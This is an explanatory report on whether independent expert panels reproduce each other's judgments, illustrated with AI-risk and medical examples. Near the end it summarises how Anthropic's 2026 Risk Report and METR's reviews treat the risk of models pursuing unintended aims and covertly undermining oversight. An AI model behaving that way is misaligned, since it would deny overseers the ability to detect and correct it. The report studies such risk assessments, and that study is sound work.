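# Do independent expert panels agree about AI risk? The reproducibility of structured expert judgment

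## What it means to repeat an expert judgment

Structured expert judgment, or structured elicitation, means obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts under a fixed, documented procedure. Institutions use it when they have to make a decision for which nobody has the data. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice in 1975 and found that its experts' opinions differed widely. Analysts have since applied such methods to volcanoes, invasive species, public health and investment banking, and more recently to artificial intelligence, where measurement often cannot show how dangerous a system is or when a capability will arrive.

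A panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions under one procedure. An analyst or the group itself then combines their answers. Suppose a panel puts the probability of some AI-enabled disaster at 4%, and a regulator writes a rule around that figure. If a different dozen equally qualified people would have said 15% when given the same papers and questions, the rule depends on which experts the regulator happened to invite. Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating an elicitation produces the same answer, whether or not that answer is true.

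### How a panel arrives at a number

An elicitation starts with recruitment. According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, the current advice is to use four to ten experts. One outlier can move the average a long way in a panel of fewer than five, and each extra person beyond twelve adds very little. Deciding whom to invite is harder. Research they review found no correlation between credentials or peer recommendation and the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts, so organisers aim for a varied group instead. Nobody has established how much variety is enough, so two competent teams could recruit quite different panels for the same job.

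The organisers then write the briefing, which contains the evidence, definitions and question wording that every member receives. Practitioners disagree about when experts should see the evidence. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends a dossier that experts read in draft and add to before they meet, so that nobody relies only on the studies that come easily to mind. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, prefer to withhold background material until after the first estimates, because people anchor on numbers they have seen and adjust too little. The choice matters for repeating the exercise because panels that help to write their own dossiers will end up with different briefings unless the organisers freeze the text.

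Next, the experts make their estimates alone. For the probability of a single event, facilitators using the IDEA guide ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess, so that experts consider the extremes first. In procedures that include discussion, the facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates, usually under code names, and asks those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. The experts then revise their estimates. Finally, either the analyst combines the answers with a formula, often a plain average, or the group agrees on a joint answer.

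A worked example in the IDEA guide shows how much discussion can change a panel's estimate. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first-round mean was 10.16, although every expert but one had said 0.5 or less. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. A second panel with the same views but without the one high estimator would have started with a mean of at most 0.5, so the first-round mean depended largely on one person. This is a single question that the protocol's own developers chose as an illustration, so it does not show how often discussion helps this much.

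A drawback of discussion is that experts who have talked to one another no longer give independent judgments. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) raises this point about an engineering elicitation with eleven experts. The dependence may be only partial. In the few data sets that Hanea and colleagues cite, experts mostly kept their first estimates and changed them only when they heard a good reason. Still, ten people who have spent a day together do not provide ten independent readings of the evidence. Estimating how much the result would vary therefore means considering the number of panels as well as the number of experts.

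### What the main procedures do with disagreement

In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates over two or more rounds, and between rounds the facilitator circulates a summary of the group's answers and reasons. The organisers hope the estimates will converge. If they do not, the analyst combines the final estimates.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a two-round descendant of Delphi that puts more emphasis on open argument. The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they do not have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these estimates. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing the individual estimates beside the average so that readers can see how much the experts still disagreed.

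Facilitators who use the Sheffield framework, SHELF, help experts agree on one distribution. After private estimates and a discussion, they ask the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing everyone's views. O'Hagan, who helped to develop the framework, reports that in his experience experts have always agreed on such a distribution, though their own beliefs still differ. The agreed figure need not be near the middle of the first estimates. In his case study, some details of which he altered for teaching, five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would rise by more than 4% by 2035. Only one of the five had earlier put that chance below 25%.

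In Cooke's classical model, experts separately answer the real questions and a set of test questions whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The analysts give more weight to experts who do well on the test questions, and some experts may get none. A formula then combines the weighted answers, so any disagreement among the experts remains until that step.

A SHELF panel is supposed to end in agreement, so its agreement is almost no evidence about whether a second SHELF panel would have agreed with the first. Close final estimates from an IDEA panel are slightly stronger evidence, since its members were free to keep different estimates. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare which procedure gives the best answers. O'Hagan explains that such an experiment would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to the different procedures, and enough quantities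 whose true values later became known.

### Four ways to repeat a panel

The easiest way to repeat an expert judgment is to ask the same experts again later, which tests whether each person's opinion is stable. For *Commonalities among dental patient-reported outcomes (dPROs)*, researchers asked eleven dental experts to repeat a classification task within two weeks, before any feedback, and seven did. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, four experts estimated a correlation for young people with autism. Four and a half months later, the researchers sent them the same questionnaire, and three replied. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 0.6 would count as moderate, was 0.22, with an interval from −0.27 to 1.00. Three people are too few to say much, but the result does show that we can't assume stability. Retests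 are also harder to interpret in a field that changes as fast as AI, because an expert who gives a new answer after six months may be inconsistent or may have learned something.

A second option is to recruit a new panel from the same pool. In the cleanest version, the organisers randomly divide one list of eligible experts into groups and give each group the same briefing, questions and procedure, with no contact between groups. These groups are parallel panels, and this is the design that counts as a replication of the panel. Only the people and what they happen to say to each other vary. The answers will still differ somewhat by chance, depending on which experts are assigned to each panel, and any difference beyond that is called between-panel variance.

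Organisers can also recruit from a different pool, for instance by asking professional forecasters a question that AI researchers have already answered. The 2023 reanalysis of the engineering elicitation grouped its experts into consultants, working engineers and academics, on the grounds that people with similar backgrounds are likely to give more correlated answers. If that is right, two panels of academics may agree partly because they are academics, and a gap between academics and consultants may reflect their training more than any unreliability in the method. Such a comparison is well worth making because it measures how much the answer depends on the experts' profession, but a gap does not show that a replication would have failed.

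Finally, organisers can keep the same pool of people and change the wording or the procedure. O'Hagan did this on his training courses, randomly assigning participants to two versions of an exercise that asked the same questions in a different order. One question asked how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the other asked the same about 2 million. About 90 people answered each version. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities to both, and the pattern recurred in all ten courses with a single reversal. In a smaller exercise on China's next Olympic medal count, he split the bottom category ("less than 60") in two, and the average probability for that range rose by 2.7 percentage points (pp), from 7.7% to 10.4%. His participants had no special knowledge of censuses or medals, and experts might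 be less affected when judging questions in their own field. But if question order can change an average, then two panels given different wordings have not answered the same question, and comparing their answers tests the effect of the wording as well as the effect of who was on each panel.

Published comparisons often change several of these things at once, such as the panelists' profession, the year, and the definition of catastrophe. The resulting gap between panels is real, but nobody can tell how much of it each change caused. From here on, this report therefore uses "replication" only for a new panel drawn from the same pool and given the same briefing and procedure. For any other design, it is more useful to know which of those elements changed.

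### Agreement inside a panel, agreement between panels, and accuracy

Medical panels often have a formal rule for internal agreement. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes the classic nine-member version, in which a panel agrees about a treatment when at least seven ratings fall in the same three-point region of the scale. These rules concern within-panel variance, the spread among the members of one group. A small spread does not necessarily mean that the answer is reliable.

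Khodyakov and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, randomly assigned 119 health-care researchers and practitioners to four parallel panels, balanced by occupation, and asked them which features define "continuous quality improvement". After feedback and discussion, disagreement within the panels fell in 36 of 43 judgments. But agreement between the four panels was only fair, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four reached the same verdict on five of the eleven features. The panels were judging the meaning of a term, and panels estimating probabilities may agree to a different extent. Still, the result is consistent with other medical work. The research protocol *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases* summarizes earlier studies as showing that the reproducibility of panel findings is rarely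 better than moderate.

The members of a panel can agree with each other but differ from another panel because the two panels understood the question differently. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes a case that shows how this could happen. A drug company convened experts to predict how patients would respond to standard care. Two were confident that patients would respond, and two were confident that they would not. Discussion revealed that the optimists, who worked in primary care, had untreated patients in mind, while the pessimists, who worked in referral centres, were thinking of patients whom standard care had already failed. Once this was clear, the panel agreed, and put the chance that the new drug would bring any benefit at 80%. If the company had recruited only from primary care, the panel might have agreed at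 once, without realising that a panel of hospital specialists would have interpreted the question differently.

Agreement between panels does not establish that their estimate is accurate. Two panels can return the same number because the evidence supports it, or because they share a misleading dossier or the same professional habits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even when two independent methods agree in its own checks, both may be wrong. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two parallel panels estimate 2% and 20%, their shared briefing did not determine the answer, and a decision maker who had seen only one estimate would have thought the matter more settled than it was.

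### Why so few AI-risk answers can be scored

The usual test of a set of probabilities is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert gives ten ranges and is 70% sure of each, about seven should contain the true value. The test needs many questions with known outcomes, but Colson and Cooke point out that analysts rarely have them, because they consult experts when the quantity is unknown.

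Forecasts of AI catastrophe are especially hard to check against outcomes. We can't confirm that a century passed without catastrophe until 2100, and no one would survive human extinction to score the forecasts. Even a safe century would barely help us choose between panels. If one panel gives catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, they give a safe century probabilities of 99% and 90%. The ratio is 1.1, so a safe century would be very weak evidence in favor of the first panel.

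Other questions depend on a condition that may never be met. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, use the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models add to the risk of cyberattacks. They ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve, meaning that it succeeds more than 90% of the time on that task and easier ones but mostly fails on harder ones. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a given type of malware. No real model will fit the description exactly. Attack statistics offer some check, but Murray and colleagues note that model capabilities and attack trends are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to identify causes. They hope to register predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI help.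 Those experiments would test individual steps in the risk model, but not its final figure for annual damage.

Analysts can also test the experts on related questions with known answers, as in the classical model, but they must assume that skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. A second panel requires neither that assumption nor a known outcome, and an institution can convene one before it has to act, but it needs enough experts. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials and found that only a minority had considered a second, distinct group. The objection was the expense, especially in rare diseases, where few people are eligible. AI risk has the same difficulty. One of SaferAI's risk models takes up to a month of part-time work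 from people who know both AI and the field under threat, and an organiser who finds ten of them will be reluctant to split them into two panels of five.

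## What agreement and disagreement between panels can show

An organiser with ten experts can put them in one panel or two panels of five. Using two panels means running the meetings twice, and the benefit depends on why the experts' answers differ.

### Four parts of an expert's answer

A simple statistical model treats each expert's answer as a sum:

answer = truth + common error + panel effect + individual deviation

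The individual deviation is whatever sets one expert apart from the rest of the panel, such as temperament or the studies that person happens to remember. The panel effect shifts the judgments of everyone in one panel but not those of other panels. A forceful member who speaks first or a group's own reading of an ambiguous term could cause one. The common error shifts the judgments of every expert in every panel. A misleading study in the briefing or a blind spot of the whole profession would cause one.

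A quantity like the density of starfish on a reef has a true value in a plain sense. An AI catastrophe is a one-off event that either happens or doesn't, so its "true" probability has to mean something like the probability a person would give after making the best possible use of all the existing evidence. People can reasonably doubt that such a number exists. We can study reproducibility without settling this, because comparing two panels' estimates with each other doesn't require a true value.

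Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the individual deviations, which is roughly how far a typical member sits from the centre of the panel. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the panel effects. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. When a panel of n experts averages its answers, the individual deviations partly cancel, and their variance falls to σ_w²/n. The panel effect is the same for all n members, so averaging does nothing to it. If organisers kept convening new panels with the same briefing, the variance of the panel means would therefore be

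σ_b² + σ_w²/n

Now subtract one panel's mean from another's. The truth and the common error are in both, so they cancel. Two panel effects and two averaged deviations remain, and since the panels had no contact, the variance of the gap is

2(σ_b² + σ_w²/n)

This cancellation limits what repetition can show. If a faulty study in the briefing raises everyone's estimate by 15 pp, both panels will be 15 pp too high and the gap between them won't change. Adding more panels would make the result more precise, but it would still be 15 pp too high. To expose a shared error, organisers have to let its source vary, for example by having a different team write each panel's briefing. The exercise would then no longer be a replication, but errors in the briefings would differ between panels and show up in the gaps.

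### More panels or more members

If σ_w were 10 pp, each panel had five members, and there were no panel effects, the variance of a panel mean would be 100/5 = 20. The gap between two panel means would have a variance of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.3 pp. The two panels would then differ by more than 6.3 pp about a third of the time by chance, so a gap of that size is no sign that anything went wrong.

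Adding panel effects with a standard deviation of 10 pp raises the variance of the gap to 2(100 + 20) = 240 and its standard deviation to 15.5 pp. Making the panels ten times larger, with 50 people each, would only reduce that standard deviation to 14.3 pp, because nearly all of the remaining variation comes from the panel effects.

Dividing the same people among more panels works much better. With k panels of n experts each, the variance of the overall average is σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn). Here is what happens to the standard deviation of that average when an organiser has 50 experts to place:

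| Arrangement | With panel effects of 10 pp | With no panel effects |
|---|---|---|
| One panel of 50 | 10.1 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Two panels of 25 | 7.2 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Five panels of 10 | 4.7 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Ten panels of 5 | 3.5 pp | 1.4 pp |

With only ten experts, the figures are 10.5 pp for a single panel and 7.7 pp for the average of two panels of five. If there are no panel effects, splitting the group doesn't change the precision of the average. The model leaves out one drawback of splitting: a very small panel may have a poorer discussion because none of its members knows some part of the subject.

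If the organisers assign experts to panels at random and give them all the same briefing, the private first estimates should contain almost no panel effects, because every panel has had the same experience so far. The effects arise during discussion, which also brings the estimates within a panel closer together and so makes the usual error bar misleading. Suppose five experts finish with a standard deviation of only 4 pp. An analyst who divides by the square root of five will report a standard error of 1.8 pp, but if discussion has introduced a panel effect of 10 pp, the real variation from one panel to the next is 10.2 pp. The four parallel panels that Khodyakov and colleagues ran on quality improvement fit this pattern, since disagreement within them mostly fell while agreement between them was only fair.

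An analyst who has only the final answers can also overestimate panel effects. Suppose five experts start with a spread of 10 pp and all move to the panel's average. The final spread is zero, yet two such panels will still typically end up about 6 pp apart, purely because they have different members. The analyst would attribute the whole gap to panel effects. The first-round estimates would show how much of it the selection of members explains.

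### What shared information costs

Experts whose errors go together are worth fewer than their number. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked this out in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where they showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case every expert's error has the same variance v, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The average of n experts then has variance v(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent experts would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

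m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

However large n becomes, m never exceeds 1/ρ. The table gives the number of independent experts that a panel is worth.

| Correlation ρ | 5 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A later note in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), examines how much one additional correlated expert contributes. At a correlation of 0.3, the tenth member of a panel adds about a twentieth of an independent expert.

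The formula and the variance model describe the same thing. If we ignore the common error, two members of one panel share only its panel effect, so the correlation between them is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). This is 0.5 in the invented case, which makes fifty members equivalent to about two independent experts. If we include a possible error from a shared briefing, also with a standard deviation of 10 pp, the correlation within a panel rises to two thirds, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most one and a half independent experts. Members of different panels who read the same briefing have a correlation of one third, so any number of such panels is equivalent to at most three independent experts.

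Briefing experts on good evidence brings them all closer to the truth, but averaging their answers as if each had found that evidence separately gives it too much weight. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with this case, in which experts' opinions are dependent because they share information. Suppose ten experts all read one study, each also has one piece of private experience that is exactly as informative, and each gives the two equal weight. Averaging their answers gives the study half of the total weight, although it is only one of eleven equally good pieces of evidence. The error variance of that average is about three times what an analyst could achieve by counting each piece once. To do so, the analyst would need to know what the experts had read and how they had used it, which a list of probabilities does not show.

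An organiser must give every panel the same briefing to test reproducibility, but may need panels that have read different things to get the best estimate. Nobody knows how correlated AI experts' errors about catastrophe are, because measuring this directly would take many questions about AI catastrophe with known answers. But calculating a plain standard error means assuming the correlation is zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

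### How little two panels reveal

If σ_w is 10 pp, two parallel panels of five would come within 2 pp of each other about 25% of the time with no panel effects and about 10% of the time with panel effects of 10 pp. Such a close match is therefore only 2.4 times as likely without panel effects as with them. A gap of more than 20 pp is much stronger evidence, because it would occur about once in 640 pairs through chance selection alone but about once in five with panel effects of 10 pp. A single pair of panels can therefore give good evidence that a procedure is unreliable, and much better evidence of this than it could give that the procedure is reliable.

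The size of the panel effects is even harder to estimate. Dividing the gap between two panels by the square root of two estimates the standard deviation of panel means. This also estimates σ_b if the panels are large enough for individual deviations to average out. With two panels and normally distributed effects, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. For example, panels that answer 4% and 10% yield an estimate of 4.2 pp and an interval from 1.9 to 135 pp. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 100%, their standard deviation cannot exceed 50 pp, so the interval sets no useful upper limit.

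The interval shrinks quickly at first as organisers add panels. With three panels it runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate, with five from 0.60 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.69 to 1.8 times. Few AI-risk projects could recruit enough experts for ten panels. It is easier to ask two panels many questions. If the panel effects on different questions were independent and similar in size, twenty questions would narrow the interval to between 0.77 and 1.4 times the estimate. But the effects may well not be independent. If one panel is more pessimistic than the other, its estimates will be higher on all twenty questions, and the analyst will in effect have measured the same difference twenty times.

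### Summary scores and small probabilities

Researchers who compare panels on many questions often report a single score. Kappa is for verdicts in categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". It is the agreement that the panels achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two panels each judge 20 hazards and give the same verdict on 18 of them. If each panel calls ten hazards acceptable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each calls 18 acceptable, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. Kappa is often low when panels put nearly everything in one category, as they do when judging rare disasters. It also depends on where the organisers draw the line between categories. With a cut-off at 5%, panels that answer 4% and 6% count as disagreeing,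 while panels that answer 6% and 60% count as agreeing.

The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical answers. When two panels answer the same set of questions, it is the share of the total variance in their answers that comes from real differences between the questions rather than disagreement between the panels. If the disagreement has a standard deviation of 5 pp and the questions range widely, with a standard deviation of 25 pp, the score is 0.96. If all the questions concern unlikely events and their standard deviation is only 3 pp, the same amount of disagreement gives a score of 0.26. Scores from studies with different questions are therefore not comparable. Some versions also ignore a constant difference, so the score can be perfect even when one panel is always 10 pp higher than the other.

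Analysts also use "intraclass correlation" for σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), where σ_b² is the variance between panels and σ_w² is the variance within them. This is the share of the variance on one question that depends on which panel an expert sat in. A high value indicates poor reproducibility, whereas a high intraclass correlation across questions indicates good reproducibility. A reader therefore has to check which one a study reports.

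Differences in percentage points are misleading when probabilities are small. Panels that put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and 1% are less than 1 pp apart, but a regulator who multiplies each probability by the number of deaths will get expected death tolls that differ tenfold. The usual remedy is to compare log-odds as well. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). They change by 0.04 between 50% and 51%, by 0.70 between 1% and 2%, and by 2.3 between 0.1% and 1%. However, an answer of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, and the difference between 0.001% and 0.01% looks enormous on this scale, although many people who give such numbers mean only "very unlikely". Reporting both scales makes it easier to notice when one of them is misleading.

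The scale used to average forecasts also affects how reproducible a panel's answer is. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 20%, their plain average is 4.4%, and averaging their log-odds gives 0.76%. Replacing the fifth expert with someone who says 1% cuts the plain average to 0.64%, about a seventh of what it was, and the log-odds average to 0.40%, roughly half. An organiser who wants stable answers will prefer the log-odds average, or the median, which is 1% in both cases. But these methods are more stable because they give the outlier less influence, which makes the panel's answer less accurate if the outlier is right.

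### Why ideal reasoners would agree

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two experts who reason ideally cannot exchange their answers and still differ. His theorem concerns two people who begin with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They then receive different evidence and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

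An engineering version of an example from Aumann's paper shows why the condition has to be so strong. One of a machine's four components is faulty, each is equally likely to be the one, and the machine is dangerous if the fault is in component 1 or 4. The first engineer's test shows whether the fault is in the first two components or the last two. The second engineer's test shows only whether it is in component 4. Each knows how the other's test works. The fault is in component 1. The first engineer has narrowed it down to 1 or 2 and puts the chance of danger at one half. The second has only ruled out 4 and puts it at one third. They still disagree even though each can work out the other's estimate.

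Suppose the engineers now announce their numbers in turn. The first says one half, and the second learns nothing, because the first would have said that whatever the test showed. The second says one third, which reveals that the fault is not in component 4. If the first engineer had been deciding between 3 and 4, he or she would now know the fault was in 3 and would lower the chance of danger to zero. Instead the first repeats one half, so the second infers that the fault is in 1 or 2 and also moves to one half. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such a dialogue always ends in agreement when the number of possibilities is finite. The Delphi method has a similar structure.

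Real panels fall short of these assumptions in several ways. Experts rarely begin with the same prior, since one may have spent a career watching predictions of disaster fail while another investigated accidents. Ziv Hellman has shown that people with nearly equal priors must end up with nearly equal probabilities, but the priors of AI researchers may be very far apart. Experts also doubt each other's reasoning, and someone who thinks a colleague has misread the evidence has no reason to assume that the colleague applied Bayes' rule correctly. Experts may also interpret the question differently, as the drug company's specialists did when they had two kinds of patient in mind.

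Parallel panels don't talk to each other, so the theorem does not require their first answers to match. It becomes useful when the organisers let the panels exchange evidence afterwards. If their answers then converge, the original gap probably came from differences in information, although people also give way out of politeness or fatigue. If the panels still disagree after a long and honest exchange, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed, and the organisers can check the priors, the reasoning and the wording for the cause. Cooke (2007) expects experts to disagree wherever the uncertainty is substantial. In his view, the scientific method is what brings them to agreement, which would make it unrealistic to expect a two-day workshop to do so.

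Even perfect agreement can hide ignorance. If two coins are tossed and each of two people sees a different one, both will say the chance that the coins match is one half. They will keep agreeing however often they repeat their estimates, but if they told each other what they had seen, they would know for certain whether the coins match.

### When experts hold different models of the world

The variance model works best when experts' answers scatter around a common centre, but experts on AI risk may instead belong to distinct schools of thought. Suppose half of the eligible experts think AI will remain a controllable tool and put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while the other half expect it to escape control and put the chance at 40%. A panel of five with one member from the second school averages 9.6%, and a panel with four averages 32.4%. More than a third of randomly drawn panels would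 be at least that lopsided. Two parallel panels could therefore easily report 10% and 32% with no panel effect and no one changing their mind.

The organisers could prevent this by balancing the schools in every panel. The answers would then be highly reproducible, at around 21%, but none of the experts believes that figure. It would also depend on the organisers' decision to invite the schools in equal numbers. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) objected to averaging experts' views on climate change in this way, arguing that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. When experts disagree because they have different models of how the world works, an average hides that disagreement, which is the most useful thing they have to report.

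The reply is that a regulator who must approve or refuse a system still needs a number. The regulator will end up giving some weight to each school, and it is better to do so openly than by instinct. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) starts from the principle that decisions should rest on all available information, and concludes that experts' distributions should be combined into one.

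The two positions are easier to reconcile once the decision is specified. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. Both schools then favor it, so the regulator doesn't need an average. If the threshold is 10%, the choice depends on how much the regulator trusts each school, and the safeguard is worthwhile unless the regulator is more than about 79% sure that the first school is right. Whether the regulator is that sure is an easier question to answer than what the average expert thinks. This approach is also consistent with Keith's point, because the weights reflect a judgment about the two models, not the number of experts who hold each view. However, the regulator can only do this if the panel has published its members' separate answers and reasoning.

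### The same verdict for different reasons

Two groups can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. An example from 2026 involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models the company had in July of that year were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Others are that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undiscovered, and that the company would probably contain the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic supports these claims with its experience of earlier models, its alignment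 tests and its monitoring.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, which was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Mowshowitz (2026), in a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A table that recorded only the two verdicts would show perfect agreement and omit these differences.

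This difference could lead the two organisations to opposite verdicts on a stronger model, even if neither changes its reasoning. If the risk is low because of good training and monitoring, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the model's capability is limited, each improvement weakens the case for low risk.

The review was very different from a second parallel panel. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so any error or omission in it could have misled both parties. They also knew Anthropic's conclusion before they reached their own. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Neither side gave its verdict as a probability, so they may have meant quite different numbers by "low".

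METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the company's overall conclusion about an earlier generation of models while disputing some of the reasoning, and it too cited limited capabilities. The reviewers had much wider access, including extensive non-public data, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. Asking the two organisations only about catastrophic risk would not have revealed this difference. Panels that estimate each step of a risk model, as SaferAI's do for cyberattacks, can help an analyst see where two groups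 disagree even when their overall estimates match.

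## Controlled experiments with parallel groups

Doctors face a milder version of the AI regulator's problem. Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient, so for many operations someone has to judge which patients should have them. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a panel procedure for these judgments. Other teams have since run it several times with different experts, and one of those exercises is a strict replication.

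### Three panels for the same operation

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. The organisers review the medical literature and write a list of scenarios, each describing one type of patient in detail. A scenario for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, might specify severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two vessels, a very positive stress test and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.

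The experts first rate every scenario at home on a scale from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse). The panel then meets for a day or two under a moderator. The members see how everyone rated each scenario, discuss the ones on which they differ, and rate the whole list again privately. As in the IDEA protocol, nobody presses them to agree. An operation counts as inappropriate for a type of patient if the median rating is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9. If the ratings are widely split, the operation counts as uncertain whatever the median. In a further round, the experts decide which of the appropriate operations are also necessary, meaning it would be improper not to offer them.

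In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran this procedure with three panels for coronary revascularization and three for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Specialty societies nominated the experts, and the researchers drew nine for each panel by stratified random sampling, which balances the mix of specialties. The three panels for each operation rated the same scenarios without contact with one another.

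| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart operation inappropriate | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart operation necessary | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed slightly more often about inappropriate operations than about necessary ones, but kappa was much lower for inappropriate operations because of the effect of rare categories described earlier. An average agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.52 imply that chance agreement was about 90%, the level expected if each panel called roughly 5.5% of the scenarios inappropriate.

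If two such panels rate the same 1,000 scenarios and each calls 55 inappropriate, they can agree on 950 overall only if both reject the same 30 and each rejects another 25 that the other accepts. The panels then agree 95% of the time, but when one calls an operation inappropriate, the other does so only about 55% of the time. The same calculation for necessary heart operations puts chance agreement at about 55%, because the verdicts were more evenly divided. If one panel called a scenario necessary, another would have had about a 90% chance or better of doing the same.

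The difference mattered when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's verdicts to patients who had undergone the operations. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so an auditor using one panel's criteria would have reported about twice as many inappropriate operations as an auditor using another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. When a category contains very few cases, a handful of disputed scenarios can double its size. The researchers concluded that the method may be useful for comparing populations, but that doctors should not rely on it alone when treating an individual patient.

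Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-offs. In a panel of nine, one member who lowers a rating from 4 to 3 can lower the median too, changing the verdict from uncertain to inappropriate. A Spanish heart panel described by Fitch and colleagues had to reconvene because of 90 possible contradictions among some 2,000 verdicts. For example, a patient with a reassuring stress test might qualify for an operation when an otherwise identical patient with a worrying one did not. Most of the contradictions were borderline cases where a small shift by one or two members would have changed the verdict.

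Fitch and colleagues also suggest that panels are more reliable when they have good trials to reason from. They note that the evidence on coronary revascularization was much stronger than the evidence on hysterectomy, and that the heart panels agreed more. That is true in percentage terms, but the two kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical. Much of the gap in raw agreement arises because the hysterectomy verdicts were more evenly divided, which makes disagreement by chance more likely. The idea is plausible, but a comparison of two operations can't settle it, and Fitch and colleagues call it a conjecture that needs further study.

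Running three panels is expensive, so analysts are tempted to estimate reproducibility from one. A team at Erasmus University in Rotterdam built software that showed doctors a panel's verdicts on treatments for an enlarged prostate and the probability that the panel would reach the same verdict if the process were repeated. For one type of patient, it displayed 96% for surgery and 98% for alpha-blocker drugs. The team calculated these probabilities from the pattern of ratings across all the scenarios. This can smooth out stray ratings, but a single panel's ratings cannot show how far its discussion moved everyone in the same direction, so a different panel could disagree more often than the percentages suggest.

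### Changing the meeting and the membership

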